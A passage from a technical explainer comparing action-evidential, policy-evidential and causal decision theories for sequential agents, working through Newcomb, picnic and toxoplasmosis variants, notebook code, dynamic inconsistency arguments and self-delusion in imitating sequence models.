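A policy can also depend on what happens. Suppose the agent plans to leave the first kitten alone and to pet the second only if the agent has fallen ill in between. The second condition becomes `OBSERVE pet_2 == ill_1`, and the probability of illness on day one rises from 2.9% to 10.8%. The only change to the plan is an instruction for when the agent is ill, but that instruction affects the agent's forecast even if the agent stays well and never carries it out.

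The two-step formula in Leike and Everitt's notebook shows why:

$$\mu(e_1\mid\pi)=\frac{\sum_s\mu(s,\,a_1,\,e_1,\,\pi(a_1e_1))}{\sum_{e}\sum_s\mu(s,\,a_1,\,e,\,\pi(a_1e))}.$$

Each possible first percept is weighted by the probability that it occurs *and* that the agent then acts as planned. A percept therefore looks more likely when the agent plans a likely response to it than when the agent plans an unlikely one.

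This seems exploitable, and Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent could make rain improbable by planning to do something improbable if it rains. Suppose the chance of rain is 50%. An outdoor picnic has utility −10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, while an indoor picnic has utility −3 in any weather. Afterwards the agent walks home with its umbrella open or folded, and the wrong choice for the weather subtracts 1. The agent's model assigns a 99% probability to the right choice in either weather. If the agent plans to make the right choice, the chance of rain stays at 50%, the outdoor picnic is worth about −5, and the agent should stay indoors. If it plans to keep the umbrella folded in all weather, conditioning on the plan removes 99% of the rainy runs and 1% of the sunny ones. The chance of rain falls to 1%, and the outdoor picnic is worth 0.01 · (−11) = −0.11.

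This plan is not time consistent, because if it did rain, the agent would prefer to open its umbrella. The policy-evidential theory therefore does not recommend it.

Everitt and colleagues say only that *most* such plans fail, and some do pass. Suppose the agent has two equally good umbrellas and almost always uses the black one. Planning to use the red one if it rains, and the black one otherwise, passes the test because the agent would have no reason to change its mind in the rain. This plan again lowers the chance of rain to 1% and makes the outdoor picnic look better than the indoor one. Planning to use the black one in the rain also passes, but it favours staying indoors. The definition allows both plans, although the colour of an umbrella is no evidence about the weather.

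The trouble arises because, when conditioning on a policy, the theory checks each run only against the instruction for the situation that arises in that run, so "folded if it rains" removes only rainy runs. The program could instead draw the policy as a variable before it draws the weather. MacDermott and colleagues define an evidential theory for single decisions that conditions on such a variable, the decision rule. If the weather and the rule are independent, conditioning on the rule leaves the chance of rain at 50%. But the modeller must then specify how the instructions for different situations combine into one rule, which the probabilities in μ do not determine.

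The probability of the policy being conditioned on also falls quickly as the policy gets longer. In the parasite program, extended to 100 days, only about one run in ten billion contains no petting. Over an infinite lifetime, a policy typically has probability zero, which is another reason the definition needs a finite lifetime. Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on the action-evidential theory rather than the policy-evidential one, partly because they found the latter hard to formalize in their setting.

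### Intervening on a plan

A causal agent could also consider its whole policy, by intervening on every remaining action at once. Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the same prediction of the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. With all the action lines overwritten, no action probabilities remain, and the prediction is

$$\mu(e_t\mid h,\mathrm{do}(\pi_{t:m}))=\sum_s\mu(s\mid h)\sum_{e_{t+1},\dots,e_m}\ \prod_{i=t}^{m}\mu(e_i\mid s,h_i\,\pi(h_i)).$$

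Start with the sum over the last percept, $e_m$. It appears only in the last factor, and the probabilities of all its values add up to one whatever happened earlier, so that factor disappears. The same is then true of $e_{m-1}$, and so on back to $e_{t+1}$. What remains is

$$\sum_s\mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e_t\mid s,h\,\pi(h)),$$

which is the prediction after intervening on $a_t$ only. In the parasite program, overwriting `pet_2` as well as `pet_1` leaves the probability of illness on day one at 25%.

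The same steps fail for conditioning because conditioning keeps a factor $\mu(\pi(h_i)\mid s,h_i)$ for each later action. The policy selects one action after each history, so these factors don't add up to one, and they vary with the hidden state and earlier percepts. EDT therefore splits into two theories here, while CDT does not.

The equality concerns only one percept at a time, so causal methods can still give a policy different total values. If we overwrite both petting lines in a single edit and add up the expected costs, never petting is worth −5. The recursion gave −4.17 because it treats day one's action as evidence once that day is over. The proof also assumes that the environment responds only to actions. This assumption fails if a predictor ran the agent's policy before the first step, as in program (c), because replacing the policy could then change the first percept. MacDermott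 and colleagues' separate variable for the decision rule can represent that intervention, but setting the actions one after another cannot.

### Where the predictions differ

Expanding each prediction over the hidden state shows what the theories disagree about:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action-evidential:}\quad &\sum_s\mu(s\mid ha)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha)\\
\text{policy-evidential:}\quad &\sum_s\mu(s\mid h,\pi_{t:m})\,\mu(e\mid s,h,\pi_{t:m})\\
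\text{causal:}\quad &\sum_s\mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha)
\end{aligned}$$

The first two lines follow from the rules of conditional probability. For the third, Everitt and colleagues write the causal prediction as the joint probability of the history and the percept divided by the probability of the history, both under the intervention. Setting the current action cannot change the history, so the denominator is μ(h). In the numerator, the intervention deletes the factor μ(a | s, h), which leaves $\sum_s\mu(s,h)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha)$. Dividing by μ(h) gives the third line.

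The action-evidential and causal lines have the same second factor, so, as in a single choice, the two theories differ only in the probability they assign to each hidden state. They agree whenever the next action is equally likely in every state that is still possible given the history. In the parasite program, both give an infected agent a 50% chance of illness on day one. Their forecasts of 10% and 25% differ only because they assign probabilities of 20% and 50% to the agent having the parasite.

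The policy-evidential theory can differ in both factors. Under the plan to pet the second kitten only after falling ill, the probability of the parasite is 13.5%, and the chance that an infected agent falls ill on day one rises from 50% to 80%. That chance rises because infected agents usually pet kittens, so those that fall ill are more likely to follow the plan than those that stay well. If there is only one possible hidden state, the action-evidential and causal theories always agree, but the policy-evidential theory may still disagree with both. This happens in the picnic example, where nothing about the agent is hidden but a plan for the walk home still changes the forecast.

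## Running the sequential test problems

Everitt and colleagues tested the three sequential theories on two variants of Newcomb's problem and one variant of the toxoplasmosis problem, each with two steps. The Newcomb variants use the original stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

### Newcomb with looking

At the first step, the agent may look inside the opaque box for free. At the second step, it takes one box or both. There are six policies, with these values in dollars:

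| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

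The evidential theories give different results for the first row. Looking is equally likely whether the box is full or empty, so an action-evidential agent expects to find a full box half the time. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on taking one box afterwards. Of 1,000 runs in which the agent looks, 500 have a full box, and the agent takes one box in 495 of those. It also takes one box in 5 of the 500 runs with an empty box. Conditioning on the whole plan therefore leaves 500 runs, 495 of them with a full box, so the policy-evidential agent values the plan at $990,000.

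But this plan is not time-consistent. Once the agent has looked, its action is no longer evidence about the contents. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whether the agent sees the million ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or an empty box ($1,000 against nothing). Under either evidential theory, the agent therefore changes its mind at the second step and takes both.

The only time-consistent policy that involves looking is to look and then take both boxes. An action-evidential agent values this policy at $501,000, and a policy-evidential agent values it at $11,000. Both value not looking at $990,000, so they would pay up to $489,000 and $979,000 respectively to avoid looking. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether it looks.

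### Newcomb with precommitment

In this variant, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing comes before the prediction, and the model assumes that the predictor always forecasts one-boxing for an agent that has signed. The box is then certain to be full, and taking both brings $1,001,000 minus the fine, or $999,000. After subtracting the price of the contract, the values are

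| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Only the causal agent signs, because it expects $700,000 from signing and $501,000 from refusing and taking both boxes. An evidential agent expects to take one box even without a contract, so it would sign only if the price were below $10,000, the amount it expects to lose through the predictor's errors.

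If the prediction comes first, the causal agent has no reason to sign, because the contract can't cause the box to be filled. The box is full with probability 0.5, so signing and taking one box is worth $500,000 − $300,000 = $200,000, and signing and taking both is worth $199,000. The causal agent refuses to sign, which is worth $501,000.

That $501,000 is too high, since an agent that takes both boxes against this predictor earns $11,000 on average. The causal recursion gives the higher figure because it values the second action by intervention even when the agent is still at the first step. A causal agent that already treated its later two-boxing as evidence would pay up to $989,000 for the contract.

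### Sequential toxoplasmosis

The two evidential theories give different results on the third problem. The agent may have the parasite, and it first decides whether to see a doctor. The doctor charges a fee of 4 and removes any parasite. If the agent skips the doctor and is infected, it falls sick at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise meets a kitten. If it skips the doctor and is healthy, it always meets a kitten. As before, petting the kitten is worth 1 and sickness is worth -10.

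```
parasite = flip(0.5)
doctor   = flip(0.5)
if doctor:
    utility = -4
else:
    kitten = flip(0.2) if parasite else true
    if kitten:
        pet     = flip(0.8) if parasite else flip(0.2)
        utility = (1 if pet else 0) - (10 if parasite else 0)
    else:
        filler  = flip(0.5)
        utility = -10
```

The `filler` line is there because every history in the model needs two actions. An agent that is already sick has nothing left to decide, so it picks between two actions that do nothing. (The same happens after a visit to the doctor, where it makes no difference.)

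Suppose 1,000 agents skip the doctor and 500 of them are infected. Of the infected agents, 400 fall sick at once. The other 100 meet a kitten, and 80 pet it while 20 leave it alone. All 500 healthy agents meet a kitten, and 100 pet it while 400 leave it alone.

The agent starts from the last step. Among the 420 agents that leave the kitten alone, 20 are infected, so not petting is worth −10/21, or about −0.48. Among the 180 that pet it, 80 are infected, so petting is worth 1 − 10 · 80/180 = −31/9, or about −3.44. An agent following either evidential theory therefore leaves the kitten alone.

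At the first step, an action-evidential agent conditions only on skipping the doctor. It expects to fall sick at once with probability 2/5 and to meet a kitten with probability 3/5, so skipping the doctor is worth

$$\frac{2}{5}\cdot(-10)+\frac{3}{5}\cdot\left(-\frac{10}{21}\right)=-\frac{30}{7}\approx-4.29.$$

A policy-evidential agent keeps only the runs that fit its whole plan. The plan names one of the two filler actions, so 200 of the 400 sick agents fit it, along with the 420 that leave the kitten alone. The probability of falling sick at once is then 200/620 = 10/31, and skipping the doctor is worth

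$$\frac{10}{31}\cdot(-10)+\frac{21}{31}\cdot\left(-\frac{10}{21}\right)=-\frac{110}{31}\approx-3.55.$$

(One line of the paper by Everitt and colleagues gives the probability of sickness as 20/31, but the two probabilities have to add up to one, and their final value uses 10/31.)

Seeing the doctor is worth −4. The action-evidential agent goes, but the policy-evidential agent doesn't. A causal agent also goes, because it would pet a kitten if it met one and so values skipping the doctor at −22/5, or −4.4.

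The policy-evidential agent's original choice depended on a meaningless action that happened to exclude half of the sick agents. Everitt and colleagues instead explain that the agent treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. Suppose a sick agent has only one filler action, so that all 400 fit the plan. The plan then keeps 820 agents, of whom 420 are infected. The probability of the parasite is 51%, slightly higher than before, because most agents that meet a kitten are healthy and the plan can exclude only agents that meet one. Skipping the doctor is now worth −210/41, or about −5.12, so the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too.

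The explanation does fit a slightly different program, which draws a disposition for every agent at the start:

```
would_pet = flip(0.8) if parasite else flip(0.2)
```

Conditioning on `would_pet = false` keeps 400 healthy agents and 100 infected ones, including infected agents that never meet a kitten. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, and the agent skips the doctor for the reason Everitt and colleagues give. But the policy-evidential theory conditions only on what the agent does in the situations that arise, as in the picnic example.

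### Reproducing a row

The Python notebook by Leike and Everitt calculates all these values with exact fractions. For each problem, the user lists the hidden states, percepts and utilities, and gives the model as a dictionary of probabilities. For example, the entry `('N', 'TNK'): Fraction('0.2')` means that an agent with toxoplasmosis (T) that did not see the doctor (N) and met a kitten (K) leaves it alone (N) with probability 0.2.

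A policy is another dictionary, which gives an action for each history. To reproduce the row for skipping the doctor and leaving the kitten alone, a reader runs the notebook's cells in order, because later cells use functions from earlier ones, and then enters

```
policy = {'': 'N', 'NK': 'N', 'NS': 'N'}
saedt_value(mu, policy, E, S, u)   # -30/7
spedt_value(mu, policy, E, S, u)   # -110/31
scdt_value(mu, policy, E, S, u)    # -5
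```

The names stand for the action-evidential, policy-evidential and causal theories. The policy's last entry is the filler action after sickness. Setting the probability of `('N', 'TNS')` to 1 and that of `('Y', 'TNS')` to 0 removes the choice of filler and changes the second value to −210/41.

For the small Newcomb stakes, the reader can change the utilities in the looking example to 0, 1, 10 and 11 and the error rate `eps` to 0.2. Not looking and taking one box is then worth $8 to either evidential agent. Looking and taking both boxes is worth $6 to the action-evidential agent and $3 to the policy-evidential agent.

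The notebook labels the policy with the highest value "BEST" without checking whether that policy is time-consistent. In the policy-evidential results, it therefore gives this label to "look, then take one box", although no policy-evidential agent would carry that policy out. A separate cell calculates the values after looking, which show the inconsistency. The value functions handle exactly two steps, so a longer problem needs new code.

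### What refusing free information means

The statistician I. J. Good proved that gathering more evidence before deciding is always rational if the cost is negligible. The usual reasoning is that the information might improve the decision, and if it doesn't, the agent can ignore it. But an evidential agent that looks in the box cannot ignore what it sees, because taking both boxes is then better by its own standards.

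In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells calculates that an evidentialist facing a 90% reliable predictor would pay up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between the expected $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both. This figure matches the policy-evidential theory because Wells's agent counts its later two-boxing as evidence before it looks. An action-evidential agent would pay at most $399,000.

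David Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think paying not to look is a poor illustration of it. The agent pays to stop its later self from making a choice it now regards as a mistake. Someone might reasonably do the same by leaving their credit card at home before an auction.

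Their own example removes the later choice. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and green otherwise. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. He forgets the first round before the second, and he is certain that he would make the same choice whenever he saw red.

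John now sees red. If he doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 0.9. If he does, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged or at one that followed a green light, so the probability is between 0.5 and 0.9. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, even though paying only makes the red light less informative and doesn't affect the coin or protect him from any later decision.

This argument depends on a disputed view about how to update beliefs when one doesn't know what time it is. On a rival view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. The probability of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, so he should keep his dollar. Newcomb with looking doesn't need this assumption, so it is a safer example of EDT refusing information, even if the refusal is easier to excuse.

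An evidential agent can also change what it ought to do without avoiding information. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells considers a student who should study for a test but doesn't want to. He argues that under EDT, such a person can sometimes make it rational not to study, and may even be well advised to do so.

### Are the theories dynamically inconsistent?

Philosophers usually call time inconsistency "dynamic inconsistency". The time-consistency condition stops an agent from relying on a plan it would later abandon, but the agent may still wish it could carry the plan out. If not looking cost a dollar, a policy-evidential agent would most like to look and then take one box. But it would pay the dollar not to look, because it knows it wouldn't keep to that plan.

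#### The case against EDT

Wells devised a problem in which this costs the agent money even though a fair coin determines the contents of a box. The box holds a $6,000 check after heads and a $4,000 invoice after tails. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has already forecast which option the agent will choose, and it controls a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "free", and off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast was "buy". In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to set the light. Before choosing, the agent may look at the light or pay $2,000 not to see it.

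Before seeing the light, both theories favour taking the box for free, which is worth $1,000 on average, while buying it is worth −$2,000. But with a 99% reliable predictor, the evidential values after looking are about

| Light | Buy | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $2,900 | $2,700 |
| Off | −$3,700 | −$3,900 |

An evidentialist that looks will therefore buy the box whichever light it sees. Buying seems better under each light but worse overall because the light is on for about a quarter of buyers and about three-quarters of those who take the box for free. Wells's evidentialist foresees this and pays the $2,000 fee, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

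An agent that follows the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues does even worse here if looking is no evidence about the forecast. At the first step, it doesn't count the later purchase as evidence about the light, so it expects the light to be on half the time. It values looking and then buying at about −$400 and paying the fee at −$1,000, so it looks, buys the box and loses $2,000 on average. An agent that follows the policy-evidential theory counts the purchase as evidence, so it pays the fee, as Wells describes.

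One defence is that the evidential agent would avoid the bad result if it could commit to taking the box for free after looking. Wells replies that causal agents do well even though they cannot commit either. He accepts a weaker defence, which excuses a theory only if no rival theory can avoid the same bad result without such a commitment.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed objects to the comparison between evidentialists and causalists in Wells's example. He derives four possible decision problems from the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* that Ahmed's objection is that the two agents already differ at the first step, since each knows which theory it will follow at the second.

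Weatherson's own example avoids this complaint. An agent sees a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down" to a demon, who has predicted the agent's strategy and then guesses how the coin landed. Every agent says "Up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist compares 44 for a correctly predicted "Down" with 34 for a correctly predicted "Up", and says "Down". The demon can then tell how the coin landed, and the strategy earns 42 on average. Always saying "Up" gives the demon no information about the coin and earns 127 on average, because the prize is 400 if the demon guesses wrongly after heads. An evidentialist that could choose a strategy before the toss would always say "Up", but it abandons that strategy once it sees tails. Agents following some causal theories keep to the strategy and others don't, because the theories differ on choices in which each option is best if the demon has predicted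 it.

#### The case against CDT

Causal agents have a similar problem. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a sequence of choices in which a causal agent is certain to lose money. In the version that Schwarz describes in *More troublesome sequential choices*, the agent can first pay $0.20 to avoid a later offer. In that offer, the agent may buy at most one of two boxes for $1. A reliable predictor has put $3 in each box that it predicted the agent would not buy.

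The predictor can have predicted the purchase of at most one box. The causal agent therefore believes that at least one box has a probability of one half or more of containing $3, which makes that box worth at least $1.50. The agent will buy a box if offered one, but at the first step it can foresee that the predictor will probably have left that box empty. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, the purchase loses $0.25 on average, so the agent pays $0.20 to avoid it. It could have kept its money by refusing to pay and then buying nothing.

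This argument assumes that the agent, at the first step, treats its later purchase as evidence. The causal theory of Everitt and colleagues doesn't do that, as its $501,000 in the precommitment problem showed. Suppose its model assigns probability 1/3 to buying each box and 1/3 to buying neither. It then values the later purchase at 2/3 · $3 − $1 = $1, so it doesn't pay to avoid the offer. Its plan is consistent, but it buys a box and loses $0.25 on average, more than the $0.20 it would have paid to avoid the offer.

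*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes another way to exploit a causal agent, by offering one bet as part of the choice and another straight afterwards. In program (a) of the small Newcomb's problem, an agent taking both boxes assigns a causal probability of 0.5 to the closed box being full, so it will pay $0.49 for a ticket worth $1 if the box is full. After acting, it conditions on having taken both boxes, which lowers the probability to 0.2. It will then sell the ticket for $0.21, losing $0.28 on the ticket whatever the box contains.

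*Subjective Causality* (2024) predicts that agents using causal models will be dynamically consistent when they carry out a series of interventions. This is compatible with the betting argument, in which the agent intervenes only once and the problem comes from learning what its own action indicates. A causal agent that never updated on its past actions would avoid the bets, but it would also ignore evidence about the hidden state.

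Schwarz considers the principle that an agent should be able to rationally carry out any plan it could rationally choose. Schwarz finds that some forms of CDT violate this principle even when no relevant information about the world arrives between the plan's steps.

*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (*Theory and Decision*, 2024) argues that every decision theory satisfying two attractive postulates faces a similar charge of dynamic inconsistency, given the epistemic assumptions behind the charges against EDT and CDT. Anyone who wants a consistent theory must then reject a postulate or question the assumptions. By Wells's weaker standard, inconsistency alone would therefore be a poor reason to prefer one theory to the other. EDT's loss in the problem with the light would still count against it, because CDT avoids that loss without binding itself.

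## Modelling choices that reverse the recommendation

The causal agent's recommendation in the test problems depends on both its decision theory and how the modeller represents the problem. The modeller can reverse the recommendation without changing the probability of any history of actions and percepts.

### Moving uncertainty out of the hidden state

In Newcomb with looking, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues describe a transformation that removes the hidden state from any model μ. It builds a second model μ′ with only one possible hidden state, $s_0$, by adding up the probabilities over all the old ones:

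$$\mu'(s_0,h)=\sum_s\mu(s,h).$$

In the new model, every history h keeps its probability, but a fact that was settled, though unknown, is now decided by chance. The box has no contents until the agent looks inside or takes it. If the agent doesn't look, the environment puts the million in the box with probability 0.99 after one-boxing and 0.01 after two-boxing.

The evidential values use only the probabilities of actions and percepts, so neither evidential theory changes its advice. The causal theory weights each hidden state by its probability given the history. There is now one state with probability 1, and the causal prediction becomes

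$$\mu'(e\mid h,\mathrm{do}(a))=\mu'(e\mid s_0,ha)=\mu(e\mid ha),$$

which is the action-evidential prediction. The causal agent's values in dollars change as follows:

| Policy | Contents in the hidden state | Contents left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 |

With this change, a causal agent that was indifferent to looking would pay to avoid it. In the precommitment problem, it would refuse a contract it would previously have signed. It would still differ from a policy-evidential agent. In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, the altered causal agent leaves the kitten alone but sees the doctor, while the policy-evidential agent avoids the doctor.

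The opposite move does as much damage. Suppose half of all students study, and that 80% of those who study pass the exam, against 20% of the rest:

```
study = flip(0.5)
pass  = flip(0.8) if study else flip(0.2)
```

A modeller could get the same joint probabilities from a hidden state that settles the result in advance:

```
fated = flip(0.5)
study = flip(0.8) if fated else flip(0.2)
pass  = fated
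```

In this version a causal agent has a 50% chance of passing whatever it does, so it stays in bed.

Everitt and colleagues require their model to be read causally, so anyone who knows how exams and boxes work can rule out the second exam program and the box without contents. But a record of actions and percepts alone is not enough to distinguish the two versions.

### Planned actions as evidence

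The sequential causal theory intervenes only on the next action. When it evaluates the second step of a plan, it conditions on the first action as part of the history. Everitt and colleagues say that past actions are evidence about the hidden state for all their agents. In a plan, however, the "past" includes actions the agent is still only considering.

The effect appears if we delay the symptoms in the toxoplasmosis problem by one step. The paper does not include this case, but the values follow from its definitions.

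```
parasite  = flip(0.5)
pet       = flip(0.8) if parasite else flip(0.2)
utility_1 = 1 if pet else 0
wait      = flip(0.5)
utility_2 = -10 if parasite else 0
```

The first percept reveals only whether the agent enjoyed a kitten, and the second action, `wait`, does nothing and carries no information. If the agent pets the kitten, its history at the second step includes that action, so the probability of the parasite is 0.8 and the expected utility is −8. The pleasure of petting adds 1, for a total of −7. If the agent doesn't pet the kitten, the probability is 0.2 and the total is −2. The causal agent therefore chooses not to pet the kitten. These totals match EDT's values in the one-shot problem, where CDT's values were −4 for petting and −5 for not petting.

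Petting still has no effect on the parasite, and the agent still intervenes on each action when evaluating it. The only change is that the bad news arrives a step later, when the petting already counts as evidence in the formula.

To get the causal values back, the agent can intervene on every action in the plan. When it evaluates step i of a plan that starts at step t, it then weights the hidden states by

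$$\mu(s\mid h_t)\prod_{j=t}^{i-1}\mu(e_j\mid s,h_ja_j),$$

rescaled to sum to one. This product has a factor for each planned percept but none for the planned actions. In the delayed problem the probability of the parasite stays at 0.5, so petting is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and not petting −5.

This repair doesn't settle what the agent should believe once it has actually petted the kitten. Suppose `wait` is replaced by a choice of whether to buy a cure that costs 7 and prevents the loss of 10. Before petting, the parasite has probability 0.5, so the expected loss is 5 and the best plan is to pet and not buy the cure. If the agent then conditions on having petted, the probability rises to 0.8, the expected loss rises to 8, and it buys the cure. An agent that foresees this compares 1 − 7 = −6 for petting with −5 for not petting, so it doesn't pet the kitten, because petting would lead it to buy the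 cure.

An agent that never treats its own actions as evidence pets, doesn't buy the cure and never changes its mind. But if the parasite influenced its choice, 80% of agents in its position are infected, and they lose 8 on average without the cure instead of 7 with it. So whether an agent should treat its past actions as evidence depends on whether the hidden state influenced them.

### Self-delusion in agents that imitate

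One line of work on adaptive control holds that an agent's own actions provide no evidence by themselves. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, describe a statistician who fits a model to data and then draws a simulated data set from it. She would never use the simulated data to update the model, because they only reflect what the model already implies. Now suppose the source of the original data takes her simulation as an input and returns new data. She should learn from the new data, and she needs to know what she sent in order to interpret them. But the update should not include the probability that the model gave to her simulation. Bayes' rule leaves this probability out if she treats the simulation as an intervention.

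Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, apply this to sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from many such games:

```
prize = uniform(box_1, box_2)
opens = prize
wins  = (opens == prize)
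```

The model predicts the expert perfectly. An agent that does not know where the prize is can also use the model to choose a box, by sampling `opens`. But if it then conditions on having chosen box 1, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, and it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had chosen that. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Overwriting `opens` instead of conditioning on it leaves the probability of winning at the correct value of one half.

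This fix works only if the model includes the prize's location. If we treat the location as part of chance, as in the transformation above, the model contains only an action and a win that follows with certainty. It then predicts a certain win even when we intervene on the action. Ortega and colleagues accordingly say that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind the expert's actions.

Over many steps the delusion can outweigh real evidence. The second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the agent conditions on its own pulls, each pull of an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so every losing pull doubles the odds overall. If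 the agent treats its pulls as interventions, the factor of 6 disappears and a loss cuts the odds to a third.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. Of the three agents that conditioned, one settled on the best arm and two mostly repeated a wrong one. One of those two pulled the same arm 19 times although it gave a reward only five times. All three agents that intervened ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Six runs would be weak evidence by themselves, but the arithmetic explains these results.

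The same problem can affect a language model that reads its own replies as if a person had written them. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has twice corrected the order to tacos. Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. To predict the fourth word, the model should infer the user's intention from the first and third words only, with the second as context. Inferring it from all three words gives nearly the same predictions if the user's words make the intention clear, so the problem may matter little in many applications.

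The paper also proposes a way to train the right behaviour. The agent takes its own action, the expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation, and training penalizes the agent for giving the expert's action a low probability. This method needs an expert who is available during training. Once the agent acts differently from the expert, a recording of the expert no longer covers the agent's situation, and another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a game with a different hidden state. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

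Their agents also differ from those of Everitt and colleagues in using Thompson sampling, which means they sample a hypothesis from their current beliefs and do what the expert would do if it were true. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, show that such agents converge on the right way of acting if a boundedness condition related to ergodicity holds and any two hypotheses the agent cannot tell apart recommend the same policy. They stress that this is not the usual problem of maximizing expected utility.

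The 2015 paper and *Shaking the foundations*, both co-authored by Everitt and Hutter, treat past actions in compatible ways. In *Shaking the foundations*, the imitator's model learned the factor for the action from an expert. The location of the prize influenced the expert's action but not the imitator's, so the imitator's action carries no information about the location. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the factor describes the agent itself, and the parasite does influence its host's action, by making the host fond of cats. Ortega's argument therefore supports intervening on past actions for an imitator, but not for every embedded agent.

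### Whether a choice is an intervention

Glymour and Meek's single norm, maximizing conditional expected utility, makes the whole dispute turn on whether the agent's action is an intervention. A small addition to program (a) shows what they mean. The variable `will` represents an independent act of choosing, which can override the agent's disposition:

```
disposition = uniform(one, two)
prediction  = disposition if flip(0.8) else other(disposition)
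will        = uniform(none, one, two)
choice      = disposition if will == none else will
payoff      = pay(prediction, choice)
```

The predictor can't foresee `will`, so its accuracy falls to 60%. Conditioning on the choice gives

- `OBSERVE choice = one`: $6
- `OBSERVE choice = two`: $5

while conditioning on the act of choosing gives

- `OBSERVE will = one`: $5
- `OBSERVE will = two`: $6

The program and the rule are the same, and only the observed event differs. The causal values come back because of the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom of causal graphs. It implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have conditioned on a common effect. Nothing in the program influences `will`, and `will` doesn't influence the prediction.

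An agent in the original story has little reason to think it is intervening, since the predictor has a good record and the agent knows of nothing that makes it an exception. Stern gives the two-boxer's reply in *The Chances of Choices*. The norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and a genuine choice is causally independent of the other factors in the model. On this view, the agent should set aside the cases in which it isn't intervening, even if those are nearly all the cases.

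#### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that the required events may not exist. In program (a) itself, the disposition fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs only because it sometimes misreads the disposition. There is no `will` to condition on. Yet the agent still faces a decision, as a robot with deterministic code does. (Overwriting the choice line needs no such event, but an agent that values its options that way is no longer just conditioning.)

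Even if some events meet the technical definition of an intervention, they may not be the agent's choices. For example, random electrical fluctuations in the muscles could make an arm reach for one box regardless of the agent's disposition. The probable results of such a twitch are a poor guide to what the agent should decide.

Schwarz also develops a problem that Stern had raised in an earlier paper. An agent can be certain that its intervention has no connection with an outcome and still, quite rationally, treat one as evidence of the other. Let `well` mean that a smoker avoids cancer:

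```
rate = uniform(0.1, 0.9)
will = flip(rate)
well = flip(rate)
```

Here `rate` represents the agent's uncertainty between two causal models, not an event in the world. In each model, `will` and `well` are independent. Observing `will = true` makes the higher rate 90% likely, so the probability of `well` rises from 0.5 to 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that maximizes conditional expected utility will act on this correlation, although its action has no effect on its health. Overwriting `will` leaves the probability of `well` at 0.5.

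In Stern's own example, which doesn't involve choice, one of two forecasters is right, and you don't know which. The pessimist gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai a chance of 0.8 each, and the optimist gives each 0.4. Seeing rain in New Orleans makes the pessimist more likely to be right, so your probability of bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67, even if you are sure that neither event affects the other.

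The obvious repair is to value the action separately within each causal model and then average the results, using the agent's present confidence in each model:

$$EU(a)=\sum_K P(K)\sum_o P(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a),K)\,u(o).$$

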